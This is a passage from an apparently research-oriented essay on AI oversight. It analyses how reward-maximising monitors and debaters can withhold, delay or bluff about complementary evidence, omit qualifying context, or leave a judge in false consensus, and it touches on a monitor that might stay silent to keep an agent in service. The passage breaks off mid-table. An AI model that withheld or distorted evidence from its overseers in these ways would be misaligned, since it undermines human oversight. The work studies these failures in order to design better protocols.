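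Chen and colleagues use an election as their example of unconditionally independent evidence. Each voter knows their own vote, the votes are arguably independent, and together they determine the result. For this kind of evidence, they prove that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. When the turns never end, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. They left open whether the game with a finite number of turns has any equilibrium.

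These two examples suggest a rough test for oversight. Traces of a single hidden fact, such as several detectors reacting to the same intrusion, resemble the broken products, while separate conditions that jointly produce an outcome, such as the password and the port, resemble the votes. The test is rough because traces of one event can also share a source of error.

Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, settled the open question for finite games under the log rule by showing that equilibria exist when the evidence is independent and that reporters delay in all of them. The proof for the Alice–Bob–Alice game starts from the condition that, for anyone who knows Alice's strategy, her first forecast must be correct on average, given that she posted it. Otherwise Bob could expect to profit by correcting it, even without evidence of his own. If Alice always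 posts the same first forecast, it must therefore equal the starting forecast.

Gao and colleagues then show that Alice leaves more money for Bob if her forecast varies with what she finds, so she must post the same forecast whatever she finds. This rules out every equilibrium except the one in which she delays, but doesn't prove that one exists. To prove that it does, they specify what Bob would believe after each forecast Alice might post, choosing beliefs that give her no reason to speak early.

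They also studied evidence that fits neither kind of independence, and found a case where Alice still reports honestly and immediately. The probabilities they give imply that her evidence is worth 0.112 bits before Bob's report and 0.092 bits after it, so each piece of evidence, taken as a whole, is a substitute for the other. They did not show that every game of this kind has an equilibrium.

### Turns, priors and the eventual truth

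Several assumptions behind these proofs are easy to meet in a debate but harder to meet on a panel of monitors. One is that everyone knows the order of turns and who goes last. A debate protocol normally fixes both. If it gives each participant a single turn, nobody can delay, and everyone reports honestly, whether or not their evidence is complementary. Monitors that watch a server continuously may have no fixed turns, and Gao and colleagues expect delay in that case too. Their results suggest that if there are more time slots than reporters and reporters choose their own slots, independent evidence will stay hidden until the number of slots left equals the number of reporters.

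Uncertainty about the last turn weakens the incentive to wait. Suppose Alice might not get her second turn in the breach game, perhaps because the judge sometimes stops early. If she knows that the agent lacks the password, she can earn 0.415 bits by speaking at once, while waiting earns her an expected 0.5 bits times the chance of speaking again. When that chance is below 83%, she speaks immediately, so waiting regardless of what she finds is no longer an equilibrium. If she knows instead that the agent has the password, she can't simply stay quiet either, because Bob would infer this from her silence.

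The reporters also need a common prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of evidence and truth is. The file monitor will wait for the network monitor only if it knows that another log exists and how much more likely a match in size is if the agent stole the file. A monitor that took its own log for routine noise would have no reason to delay its report or to make one at all.

A trained model might learn to wait without any of this knowledge, because reinforcement learning could favour late reports if they receive more reward on average. This argument extrapolates from theorems about ideal reasoners. The learning signal could also be weak. In the server example, the second monitor's average reward is 0.076 bits, and about four-fifths of it comes from the one case in 91 in which the sizes match. The model might need a great many training cases to learn to wait.

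Pay per improvement also requires someone to find out whether the breach occurred. The company could check a random sample of cases without changing the incentives, because sampling reduces every expected payment by the same proportion. The incentives would change if the company investigated only the cases with a high final forecast and paid nothing for the rest. A report that cleared the agent would earn nothing, and the theorems would no longer apply. If the company instead scored forecasts against the verdict of a stronger model, the theorems would apply to that verdict, and the monitors would earn money by predicting it even when it was wrong.

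The proofs also assume that reporters maximise their average payment and have no other interest in the outcome. A monitor that cared whether the agent stayed in service could speak or keep quiet for reasons unrelated to its pay.

### When a forecast does not reveal the evidence behind it

When Alice waits for Bob, she expects to learn what he knows from his forecast. In the breach game, she can tell that the port was closed if Bob leaves the forecast at zero, and that it was open if he raises it to 50%. Chen and Waggoner guarantee this with a distinguishability condition, which requires that different findings always lead to different forecasts.

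Read literally, their condition is stricter than these examples need, because it covers combinations of findings as well as single ones. "Password but closed port" and "open port but no password" both lead to a forecast of zero, and two detectors that disagree lead to 50% whichever gave the alarm. Neither overlap matters in the Alice–Bob–Alice game, because Alice knows her own finding and only has to work out Bob's.

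Exclusive-or evidence makes pay per improvement fail, because the evidence never comes out, whereas ordinary complements are only delayed. Suppose Alice has the morning half of the switch record and Bob has the afternoon half. Either half alone leaves an honest forecast at its starting 50%, so neither learns anything from the other's report. The sponsor pays nothing, and the three honest reports end in a false consensus, an agreement that Alice and Bob would abandon if they pooled their records.

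Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this by assuming that reporters announce their evidence as well as their forecasts. If Bob discloses the afternoon record, Alice can combine it with hers and earn a full bit. But Bob earns nothing whether or not he discloses it, so his incentives are consistent with disclosing, as he does in Kong and Schoenebeck's equilibrium, and also with staying silent. If Alice expects him to stay silent, she has no reason to speak either, because speaking on her first turn would only let him earn the bit. Silence by both is therefore also an equilibrium.

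A slight imbalance in the odds of a flip restores some incentive to report. If the agent flips the switch with a 51% chance each time, Bob's honest forecast is 49% when he has seen a flip and 51% when he hasn't. Alice can infer from his forecast whether he saw a flip, and earn nearly the whole bit. Bob gets about 0.0003 bits, so even a tiny cost of reporting would keep him silent.

The file and network logs have the same weakness. Each monitor's honest forecast stays at 1%, and the evidence is in the sizes and times the logs record. Debaters and critics usually write in words and can quote these details, so others don't have to infer them. But the first monitor still gets no reward for quoting them.

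### A laboratory test of delay

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested some of these predictions on people in laboratory markets that used the market scoring rule. They varied how they distributed the private information. In some markets it was independent given the outcome, which makes it substitutable under the log rule, and in others it was unconditionally independent, which makes it complementary. They also varied the order of trading. Some markets had a fixed sequence that all participants knew in advance, and others let participants trade when they liked. Whether participants stated probabilities directly or traded securities made no significant difference to performance.

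In the markets with a fixed sequence, people delayed their trades more when their information was complementary, and the market took longer to combine it, which supported the main prediction. Jian and Sami found no support for a further prediction, that complementary information would also increase bluffing, in which traders bet against their own information to mislead others. This fits the theorem Gao and colleagues proved soon afterwards, since holders of independent evidence in that game do better by waiting than by posting misleading forecasts.

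The predictions failed in the markets without a fixed sequence. This does not contradict the theorems, which assume a known order, but it limits how well they can predict what people will do in an open market. Gao and colleagues conclude from the experiment that traders' behaviour depends critically on whether they reason about what others know. That reasoning is probably harder when nobody can tell who will trade next, and a trader who waits also risks missing the last chance to trade.

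The fixed sequence led to more accurate forecasts overall, even though it was the setting where people withheld complementary information. So a developer who dropped fixed turns to get evidence sooner might end up with a less accurate judge.

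## When saying part of the truth pays more than silence

A reporter who delays leaves the forecast unchanged, while one who distorts speaks early and moves the judge's belief with an incomplete or misleading report. The delay theorems cover strong complements, but many pairs of evidence are neither strong complements nor strong substitutes. For these pairs, the first move with the highest reward can be a partial report.

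### Partial reports

*Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) found that this can happen even when Alice has a single yes-or-no fact to report. In a monitoring version of their example, Alice and Bob each have a detector that reads high or low. The judge initially puts the chance of a breach at 45%, and Alice's detector reads high 43% of the time. The table gives the judge's probability of a breach after hearing from one, both or neither of them.

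| What the judge has from Alice | Before Bob reports | Bob's reading is high | Bob's reading is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 70% | 25% |
| Her reading is high | 73% | 70% | 83% |
| Her reading is low | 24% | 70% | 9% |
| An ambiguous message | 64% | 70% | 53% |

Under pay per improvement with the log rule, the two readings are worth 0.325 bits together, and Alice and Bob divide that amount. In the Alice–Bob–Alice game, Alice expects 0.183 bits if she reports her reading at once and 0.171 if she says nothing until Bob has spoken. Her best plan earns 0.202. If her reading is low, she reports it on her first turn 82% of the time. The other 18% of the time, and whenever her reading is high, she sends the ambiguous message in the last row, then reveals her reading on her final turn.

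The plan works because Bob's reading changes the forecast much more when Alice's reading is low than when it is high. If the judge knows that her reading is low, Bob moves the forecast from 24% to either 70% or 9% and gains 0.240 bits on average. If the judge knows that it is high, he gains only 0.012 bits. Alice would therefore like the judge to believe that her reading is high, but the judge will discount that message if she sends it too often. If she sends it in 18% of the low cases, Bob still gains only 0.021 bits when he follows it. Alice thus avoids admitting a low reading in about a tenth of all cases, and Bob gains only slightly more in the others.

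To find the best plan in general, Kong and Schoenebeck assume that Alice commits in advance to a rule saying how often she will send each message for each thing she might know. Bob knows the rule. They defend the assumption by pointing out that if the game is repeated many times, the others will learn to interpret her messages. As long as Alice can work out Bob's evidence from his forecast, she maximises her own share by minimising his, which is

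Σₘ P(m) · I(B; Y | m).

Here m runs over Alice's possible messages, and I(B; Y | m) is the information about Y, in bits, that Bob's evidence B gives a judge who has received m. Each message contributes separately to the sum, so Kong and Schoenebeck can search for the best combination by linear programming. They also prove that Alice never needs more messages than her evidence has possible values, so two are enough for a detector that reads high or low. The running time grows exponentially with the number of possible values. For a monitor with a whole log, they would have to merge similar log contents first, so the answer would be approximate.

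### Persuading the judge that Bob has little to add

Economists study a similar problem called Bayesian persuasion. An informed sender commits to a rule for what to reveal, chosen to influence a receiver's decision. The receiver knows the rule and updates correctly, so the sender cannot change the receiver's average belief, only how that belief varies from case to case. In the detector example, the judge initially believes there is a 43% chance that Alice's reading is high. Her messages raise this to 81% a little more than half the time and lower it to 0% otherwise, so the average is still 43%.

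Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* that Alice's first move is a persuasion problem. The receiver is an imaginary decision-maker whose payoffs come from the scoring rule and who will privately learn Bob's evidence. Alice wants Bob's evidence to help this decision-maker as little as possible. A monitor rewarded this way therefore benefits from making its colleagues' evidence look redundant.

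They also show that Alice's best committed plan is approximately an equilibrium when she cannot commit, meaning that nobody can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy. If Bob expects her to follow some other plan and she switches to the best one, he misreads her messages and earns even less than if he had known about the switch. Any other plan therefore gives her a reason to deviate.

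The same method can test whether two pieces of evidence are strong substitutes, strong complements or neither. It is practical when the judge has a limited number of possible decisions and Bob's evidence can take only a few values. Anunrojwong and colleagues left larger games open, including one that only adds a second turn for Bob after Alice's last. The rush and delay theorems extend easily from two reporters to many, but the results on partial reports do not, so those results are of little use yet for analyzing a panel of five monitors.

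### Bluffing

When Alice sends the ambiguous message with a low reading, she is bluffing. Her honest forecast would be 24%, but she raises the judge's forecast from 45% to 64%. She loses 0.34 bits on average by doing this, then gains 0.47 by correcting the forecast after Bob has reported. Honestly forecasting 24% would have gained her 0.14, so she does about equally well either way, which is necessary for her to be willing to mix the two.

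As Chen and colleagues showed, honesty is the only equilibrium when the evidence is independent given the truth, but not an equilibrium at all when it is unconditionally independent. Their proof of the negative result works out what a bluff would earn. Suppose Bob takes every report at face value, and Alice, who knows a, reports as if she knew a* instead. Compared with honesty, her expected pay changes by

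Σ_b P(b) · D(p_ab ‖ p_a\*b) − D(p_a ‖ p_a\*).

D(p ‖ q) is the average number of bits a forecaster loses by posting q when the right forecast is p, and the subscripts show which evidence each forecast uses. The first term is what Alice gains by correcting Bob's forecast, averaged over the evidence b that he might have. The second is what she loses by making the false report. Because Bob's evidence is independent of hers, the forecasts in the second term are averages of those in the first. Averaging can't move the forecasts further apart, so Alice gains at least as much from the correction as she loses from the false report.

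For the bluff to be strictly profitable, Chen and colleagues require that any difference in what Alice knows would change the forecast, whatever Bob knows, and vice versa. Suppose the chance of a breach is 90% if the agent has the password and the port is open, 10% if only one of these is true, and 1% if neither is. If Alice knows that the agent lacks the password but pretends that it has it, and Bob believes her, she loses 0.69 bits at first and then gains 1.32.

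The original breach game does not meet their condition, because the password makes no difference once the port is closed. Honesty still fails there, because a trusting Bob who found the port open would raise the forecast to 100%, and Alice could then earn an unlimited amount under the log rule by lowering it to zero.

Chen and colleagues worked out an equilibrium for a restricted version of this game, which they describe with two coins that must both land heads. Alice may report honestly or as if her coin had landed heads, but she may not stay silent. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. In the breach example, Bob allows for this by raising the forecast only to 75% when the port is open. If the agent lacks the password, Alice loses 0.585 bits by bluffing and half the time gains 2 bits by correcting Bob, for an average gain of 0.415 bits. She also gains 0.415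 bits by reporting honestly.

Averaged over everything she might find, Alice gets 0.415 bits in this equilibrium. She would get 0.311 if she were always honest and Bob could rely on it, and 0.5 if she could stay silent until he had spoken. Bluffing is therefore her second choice. Under pay per improvement, it may become the best option left in a debate that requires everyone to speak on every turn, unless debaters can fill a turn with something empty. This extrapolates from a game with two coins, so it is a reason to test such formats rather than a prediction about them.

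The same incentive explains why, even with unlimited rounds, no equilibrium reveals all the evidence in a finite number of turns when the evidence is independent and meets Chen and colleagues' condition. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which all the evidence was always out after some number of turns, with Alice speaking second to last and Bob last. Both would have to be honest on those turns. But since the game continues, Alice could bluff on hers, let Bob respond, and correct him on the turn after. She would gain by doing so, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The forecast may still approach the right answer gradually, but a judge who has to stop at some point cannot be sure that the last report was honest.

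### Leaving out the context

Partial reports and bluffs in the Alice–Bob–Alice game do harm only before the final turn. Alice's reward depends on what actually happened, so she has to correct the forecast at the end to earn it. This protection disappears when nobody can check the outcome and the reward depends on how valuable a report seems to the person who has just read it, as in training on human ratings.

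*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example with a buyer and a seller of information. The buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller can make a claim that raises this to 40%, but also knows context that would then lower it to 20%. For a monitor, the claim might be that the agent opened the password file, and the context might be that someone had scheduled maintenance for that hour.

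If the event happens, moving the buyer from 10% to 40% is worth log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits, and moving the buyer to 20% is worth log₂(0.2/0.1) = 1 bit. A seller paid what these updates appear to be worth therefore earns twice as much by leaving out the context. The ratio is even larger if the buyer also allows for the event not happening. Averaged over both outcomes, using the buyer's probabilities after reading, the claim alone is worth 0.45 bits and the claim with its context is worth 0.06 bits.

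Scoring against real outcomes would reverse the incentive. Given everything the seller knows, the chance is 20%, so a buyer who hears only the claim and acts on it would lose 0.07 bits on average. A buyer who also hears the context would gain 0.06 bits on average.

The claim and the context are also complements in the sense defined earlier. On average over their possible values, the context is worth 0.0017 bits to a buyer who knows nothing else and 0.0040 bits to one who already has the claim. The context is mainly useful for qualifying the claim, and the seller who makes the claim is the one with a reason to withhold the context.

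The example assumes a fairly naive buyer. In the distribution that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use, context accompanying this claim is twice as likely to raise the probability to 50% as to lower it to 20%, which gives an average of 40%. A seller with favourable context would want to share it, so a buyer who knew that the seller had context could take its absence as bad news and put the probability at 20%. The seller gains from the omission only if the buyer doesn't know the context exists or doesn't think about why it is missing. That may well describe someone rating the output of a model that has read far more than they have. As a remedy, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting buyers get further information about an offer before they decide what it is worth. They support the proposal with proofs and a working server, but do not test how language models behave under either reward.

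### Honest agreement on a wrong belief

Complementary evidence can mislead a judge even when nobody is trying to. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their honest forecasts, each updating on what the other has announced, with no reward at stake. If they start from a common prior and reason correctly, they will end up agreeing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the exchange stops after a finite number of messages, and Scott Aaronson proved that approximate agreement comes fairly quickly even if they announce only rough summaries of their beliefs.

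As with the two halves of the switch record, two monitors can agree without having combined their evidence. Suppose each sees a random digit from 0 to 9, and a breach has occurred exactly when the digits match. Whichever digit it sees, each monitor honestly reports a 10% chance of a breach. They agree at once and have nothing to add, although comparing the two digits would settle the question. This false consensus leaves the judge with all of its initial 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

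Kong and Schoenebeck prove that false consensus cannot happen when the evidence is independent given the truth. They call a group approximately agreed when each member's remaining private evidence is worth at most a small amount ε. If the evidence is of this substitutable kind, the remaining evidence of all n members is worth at most nε together, so five monitors with at most 0.01 bits each would be missing at most 0.05 bits. This limit does not hold for complements, since each digit is worth nothing by itself but the pair is worth 0.47 bits. A judge who sees several overseers agree quickly should therefore ask what kind of evidence they have before being reassured.

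The order in which people speak can also matter. Kong (2023), in *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements*, models the brain as a group of detectives who share clues about what a picture shows, such as a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. The group reaches the same interpretation in any order when the clues are substitutes, but when they are complements, it can settle on different interpretations depending on who speaks first. Each interpretation can be stable because no single detective's clue would change it. Kong measures the problem by how much information the agreement leaves out. Although the model is about perception, its mathematics isn't specific to brains, and it uses the same log rule as the prediction markets. Two panels with the same complementary evidence could therefore reach different verdicts if their members spoke in different orders.

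False consensus needs a different remedy from strategic withholding. When two monitors are stuck at 10% in a false consensus, each has already reported its belief truthfully. A developer might suspect them of hiding something and change their rewards, but that wouldn't address the problem. The judge needs the digits, which honest monitors would provide if asked. A monitor that gains by withholding may have the same record and still not volunteer it.

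Self-interest can even lead someone to break a false consensus. Suppose again that Alice has the morning record for the safety switch and Bob has the afternoon one. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) point out that Alice can get Bob to reveal his half by giving a very weak hint about hers. For example, she could announce whether the agent flipped the switch in the morning, using a rule that makes her announcement right only 55% of the time. If Bob knows this, he can improve the forecast slightly, from 50% to either 55% or 45%, and Alice can infer the afternoon record from which one he chooses. She can then forecast the answer with certainty, earning 0.993 of the available bit while Bob earns 0.007. She has to send the hint separately from her forecast, because her forecast is 50% whatever her record shows.

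## Debaters who both see all the evidence

Alice had to persuade Bob to share the afternoon record because nobody else had it. If both had the whole record, either could show it to the judge. But a verdict reward gives one of two opposing debaters a reason to keep the judge from the truth, and every debate has a limited number of turns. Kovařík and Carey used a simplified model called feature debate to work out when the judge still reaches the truth.

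### How a feature debate works

The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 if the agent obtained the password and 0 if it didn't. The question asks for a quantity f, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see the whole list, and they announce their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
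2. A random draw decides who argues first. The debaters then alternate, with N turns each, and on every turn a debater reveals one new feature.
3. The judge, who knows how likely each possible list is, forms a belief b, the average value of f over all the lists that fit the revealed features.
4. Debater 1 receives |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that.

Debaters gain by having an answer closer to the judge's final belief than their opponent's. They can't lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this assumption by noting that an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could check that feature and penalise the lie. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal it.

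The debater who gave the higher answer wants to raise b, and the other wants to lower it. If the debater lowering b speaks last, b ends at some low value. If the other speaks last, b ends at some high value, though the two values may be equal. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those from the low value to the high one. So a debater who knows the truth does best by announcing what the judge will end up believing, whether or not it is true.

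The debate finds the truth whenever f depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them in its own N turns. If ten features matter, ten turns each are enough. Five turns each may not be enough, even though the debaters could reveal all ten features together, because the debater who would lose if the truth came out won't reveal its share. The proof also requires a debater who has every relevant feature, so it doesn't apply when each debater holds only part of the evidence, however long the debate.

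When a debate is one turn too short, the worst-case error can be 1, the largest possible. For some questions, the average error is 1/2. Kovařík and Carey prove each result with a different kind of complementary evidence.

### When every condition has to hold

Suppose a breach requires K independent conditions and all of them held. The debater arguing that there was a breach needs K turns to prove it. The opponent needs no argument and can spend its turns on irrelevant features. If even one condition had failed, the opponent could have proved in a single turn that there was no breach. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair.

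If each condition has an even chance of holding, each one the honest debater reveals doubles the judge's belief that the breach happened. With five conditions, that belief starts at 3% and reaches 50% after four turns. The fifth turn raises it to 100%, a larger increase than the first four produced together. Without that turn, the judge is left undecided about a breach that certainly happened.

Rarer conditions make the error larger. If each condition had a 1% chance of holding, a judge who was missing one would end with an estimate of 1%. A debater who truthfully answered 1 against an opponent who answered 0 would then lose 0.98. Kovařík and Carey reach an error of exactly 1 by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and requiring it to equal exactly 1, which has probability zero. The judge's estimate then stays at 0 until the last feature appears.

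Debaters who have this kind of evidence also withhold it under pay per improvement, but only until their last turn, when revealing it earns them money. The dishonest debater never has a reason to reveal it.

### When the answer depends on an odd or even count

In the exclusive-or case, the safety switch ends up in the wrong position if the agent flipped it an odd number of times. Suppose the agent had K occasions to flip it, with an even chance of a flip on each. The judge stays at 50% until the last occasion is revealed, so if neither debater has K turns, either one can keep the judge at 50%. The only optimal answer is then 1/2, even though both debaters know the true answer, which is 0 or 1. A debater who told the truth against an opponent answering 1/2 would lose half a point. The debate therefore fails whatever the agent did, whereas in the case where every condition has to hold, it fails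 only if they all do.

If flips are rare, the judge's belief swings sharply instead of staying the same. Suppose there are three occasions, each with a 1% chance of a flip, and the agent flipped the switch every time. The judge's belief starts at 3%, rises to 98% on learning of one flip, falls to 1% on learning of a second, and reaches 100% after the third. If each debater gets one turn, the one who speaks last decides the outcome. The belief ends at 98% if that debater wants it high and at 3% if that debater wants it low.

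A debater can also use complementary facts to waste an opponent's time. In another of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, a dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem, and the honest one must use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that resolves it. For example, the dishonest debater might reveal that a harmless agent opened the password file at night, and the honest one would have to answer that someone had scheduled maintenance. If the explanation takes several facts, a single accusation uses up several of the honest debater's turns.

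### Evidence that is independent given the truth

Feature debate works much better when the features are independent given the truth, the condition under which reporters rush under pay per improvement with the log rule. The log-odds of a belief b are log₂(b/(1 − b)), and each revealed item shifts them by a fixed amount,

log₂ [P(item | breach) / P(item | no breach)].

An alarm from a detector that is right 80% of the time adds log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 to the judge's log-odds, whatever the judge has already heard. Each debater therefore does best by presenting the strongest items for its own side. The order doesn't matter, because the judge's final belief depends only on the sum of the items' contributions and neither debater wants to present the other's items.

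Suppose the judge starts at 50%, the items pointing to a breach are worth 3, 1 and 1, and those pointing away from it are worth 2 and 2. With two turns each, one debater adds 4 and the other subtracts 4, so the judge ends at 50%. The full evidence adds up to +1, or 67%. The error comes from the one item left out, which a third turn would reveal.

When debaters lead with their strongest items, the judge can also estimate how much the missing evidence could matter, because no remaining item can be stronger than the last one its side used. In the example, a judge who knows that one item remains can place the correct belief between 20% and 67%. Kovařík and Carey use the same reasoning to end a debate early once the losing side can no longer catch up. No such limit exists for the even-odds switch record, where no item has any effect until the last one settles the question.

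They also give a guarantee for questions in which later features matter less and less. Debaters reveal each feature one binary digit at a time, and a change in feature i can alter the answer by at most C/2ⁱ for some constant C. After N turns each, the error is at most C/2^√N, with √N rounded down, which is C/16 after 16 turns. This guarantee is of little use for the switch record, because any single flip reverses the answer. With ten occasions, C must be at least 1,024, so the guarantee is uninformative until each debater has had more than 100 turns, although ten would be enough to settle the question.

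### The advantage of speaking last

In a feature debate, speaking second never hurts and sometimes helps. If both debaters give optimal answers, the one who argues second gains the difference between the two answers. With the three rare flips, the answers could be 3% and 98%, so the second debater would gain 0.95. The worst-case error is also at least half the gap between the low and high values. Kovařík and Carey therefore propose reversing the speaking order as a test. If this changes the debaters' rewards significantly, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

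A debate can pass this test and still leave the judge badly wrong. With even odds and one turn too few, the judge ends at 50% in either order, whether the answer requires every condition to hold or depends on whether a count is odd or even. For a developer who expects complementary evidence, a large order effect is therefore a warning, but a small one is little reassurance.

Real judges also react to order for reasons that the model leaves out. Kenton and colleagues (2024) presented the same transcripts in both orders and found no significant difference in average accuracy. This measures a judge's preference for a position on the page, not the benefit of an unanswered rebuttal. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models took part in sequential debates on subjective questions, and the model judge favoured the second speaker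 in all but one pairing. The questions had no correct answers, so the bias could not be compared with accuracy. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of legal decisions, comes closer to the proposed test. It found that reversing the order of the parties often changed a model judge's ruling, more than a consistent preference for one position would explain.

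People may instead favor the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 participants debates about detective stories in which both debaters drew on the same facts. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so some of the gap may come from differences in the stories' difficulty. Kovařík and Carey had raised the possibility that the first speaker might have an advantage in real debates, because an opening argument can frame everything that follows.

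### Getting by with fewer arguments

Developers can have both debaters write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues (2026) did, so that neither gets the last word. But a judge who knows how to interpret a reply may do better when the debaters take turns. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein considered five yes-or-no facts, two debaters who know all of them, and a listener who wants to side with the debater favored by most of the facts but can hear only two arguments. The listener announces in advance which arguments will win. The best rule gives the wrong verdict in 4 of the 32 possible cases when only one debater speaks, in 5 when both speak simultaneously, and in 3 when they take turns.

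Under that rule, a first debater who cites fact 1 loses only if the opponent can reply with fact 2. If the opponent replies with anything else, the listener can infer that fact 2, which nobody mentioned, also favours the first debater. A judge who took arguments at face value, as in feature debate, would hear one argument on each side in 30 of the 32 cases. This judge would have to toss a coin in those cases and would be wrong in 15 of them on average.

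In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) also let the judge commit to a rule. In their example, one economist can cite 32 historical cases and the other 8, but each may present just four. If the judge ranks all possible sets of four at random and picks whoever submits the higher-ranked set, the economist with fewer cases wins only about 0.2% of the time. They prove that if each debater knows what the other could have said, the error can shrink much faster as one side's advantage in available arguments grows.

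Both results concern questions where the side with more supporting facts is right. But if a breach requires five conditions and only four held, the debater arguing for a breach is wrong despite having four supporting facts to the opponent's one.

Letting debaters make claims about many features at once, an extension Kovařík and Carey suggest, helps more with complementary evidence. Suppose the switch record covers 1,024 occasions. One debater states whether the number of flips was odd or even in each half of the record. If its overall answer is false, at least one of these statements must be false too, and the opponent picks that half to dispute. After ten such steps, they disagree about a single occasion, which the judge can look up. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide,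 the number of bits the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the opponent can pick the false half only if it has seen the records for both halves.

### Experiments with a text the judge cannot see

The best-known experiments give both debaters a text and hide it from the judge. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, human judges reached 84% accuracy after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so one quotation would rarely settle them. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the text.

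The mistakes resemble some of the failures in feature debate. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. When GPT-4 played the experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotations.

A small experiment from 2026 required debaters to combine facts more explicitly. It used page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions that each depended on several facts. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. The judge couldn't read the description, but in some runs it could ask another model whether the text supported particular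 statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Fact-checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

A few fact-checks made both judges worse. The larger judge often asked about a statement from the honest debater that was true in substance, and the checker rejected it over a detail. In one case, the checker answered no when asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but not whether the government had disputed it. The smaller judge more often used the checker to confirm a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater. When an answer depends on several facts, checking only one can mislead a judge who doesn't see how they fit together.

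The 0% comes from only 39 debates, while each of the other entries comes from 318. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were still 1.9%, it would lose all 39 almost half the time. The 1.9% is also hard to interpret, because the experiment included no judge who chose between the answers without hearing a debate. Some of the wrong answers may have looked less plausible even without one.

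Neither experiment measured whether the facts were complements, and a question can depend on several passages that all support the same answer. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, which suggests part of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. The debates didn't test whether a debater would volunteer a fact that only it knew.

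The consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study come closer to that situation, because the judge had nobody else to ask. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

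## Debaters who each hold only part of the evidence

A judge facing a lone consultant has nobody else to ask, and the same problem arises in a debate when the debaters hold different records. Suppose Alice argues that there was a breach and has the password record, while Bob argues that there wasn't and has the port record. Neither can quote the other's record, so if one of them hides theirs, the judge can only wonder why.

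Economists call this situation verifiable disclosure. Each party can show or hide its evidence but cannot forge it. Economists developed the theory for sellers, litigants and companies, so applying it to AI debate is an argument by analogy. The calculations about passwords and switches illustrate that argument and are not published results.

### When silence is bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sceptical judge can sometimes bring all the evidence out. Suppose Bob has a safety rating for the agent, with every rating from 1 to 5 equally likely, and wants the judge to estimate it as high as possible. If Bob never disclosed anything, the judge would estimate 3, so Bob would do better to show a 4 or a 5. Silence would then mean a rating of 1, 2 or 3. These average 2, so he should show a 3 as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average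 1.5, so he should also show a 2. Silence can then only mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

With yes-or-no records, the judge can infer in a single step what a debater is withholding. Bob would show that the port was closed, since that rules out a breach. So if the judge knows that Bob has the port record, his silence proves that the port was open. In the same way, Alice's silence proves that the agent never got the password. The judge learns both facts even though neither debater discloses a damaging one.

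### When the judge cannot be sure that the evidence exists

Unravelling fails if the silent party may have nothing to show, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob has a rating. Bob may now be silent because he has no rating, which raises the judge's estimate after a silence to about 2.1. Bob can therefore hide a 2 as well as a 1. In general, he discloses any evidence that is better for him than what the judge would believe if he stayed silent.

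In the breach example, suppose Alice has shown that the agent obtained the password. The judge now puts the chance of a breach at 1/2, because the port was as likely to be open as closed. Bob has the port record with probability h, whatever it contains, and shows it only if the port was closed. He is therefore silent whenever the port was open, which has probability 1/2, and also when it was closed but he has no record, which has probability (1 − h)/2. After his silence, the judge should believe in a breach with probability

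(1/2) / [1/2 + (1 − h)/2] = 1/(2 − h).

An unsuspecting judge never asks why Bob is silent, so its belief stays at 1/2. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate is unsuspecting in this sense. The table compares the two judges. Its last column averages the unsuspecting judge's belief over the cases where Bob shows a closed port and those where he says nothing.

| Chance that Bob has the record | Correct belief after silence | Unsuspecting judge after silence | Unsuspecting judge on average |
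|---|---|---|---|
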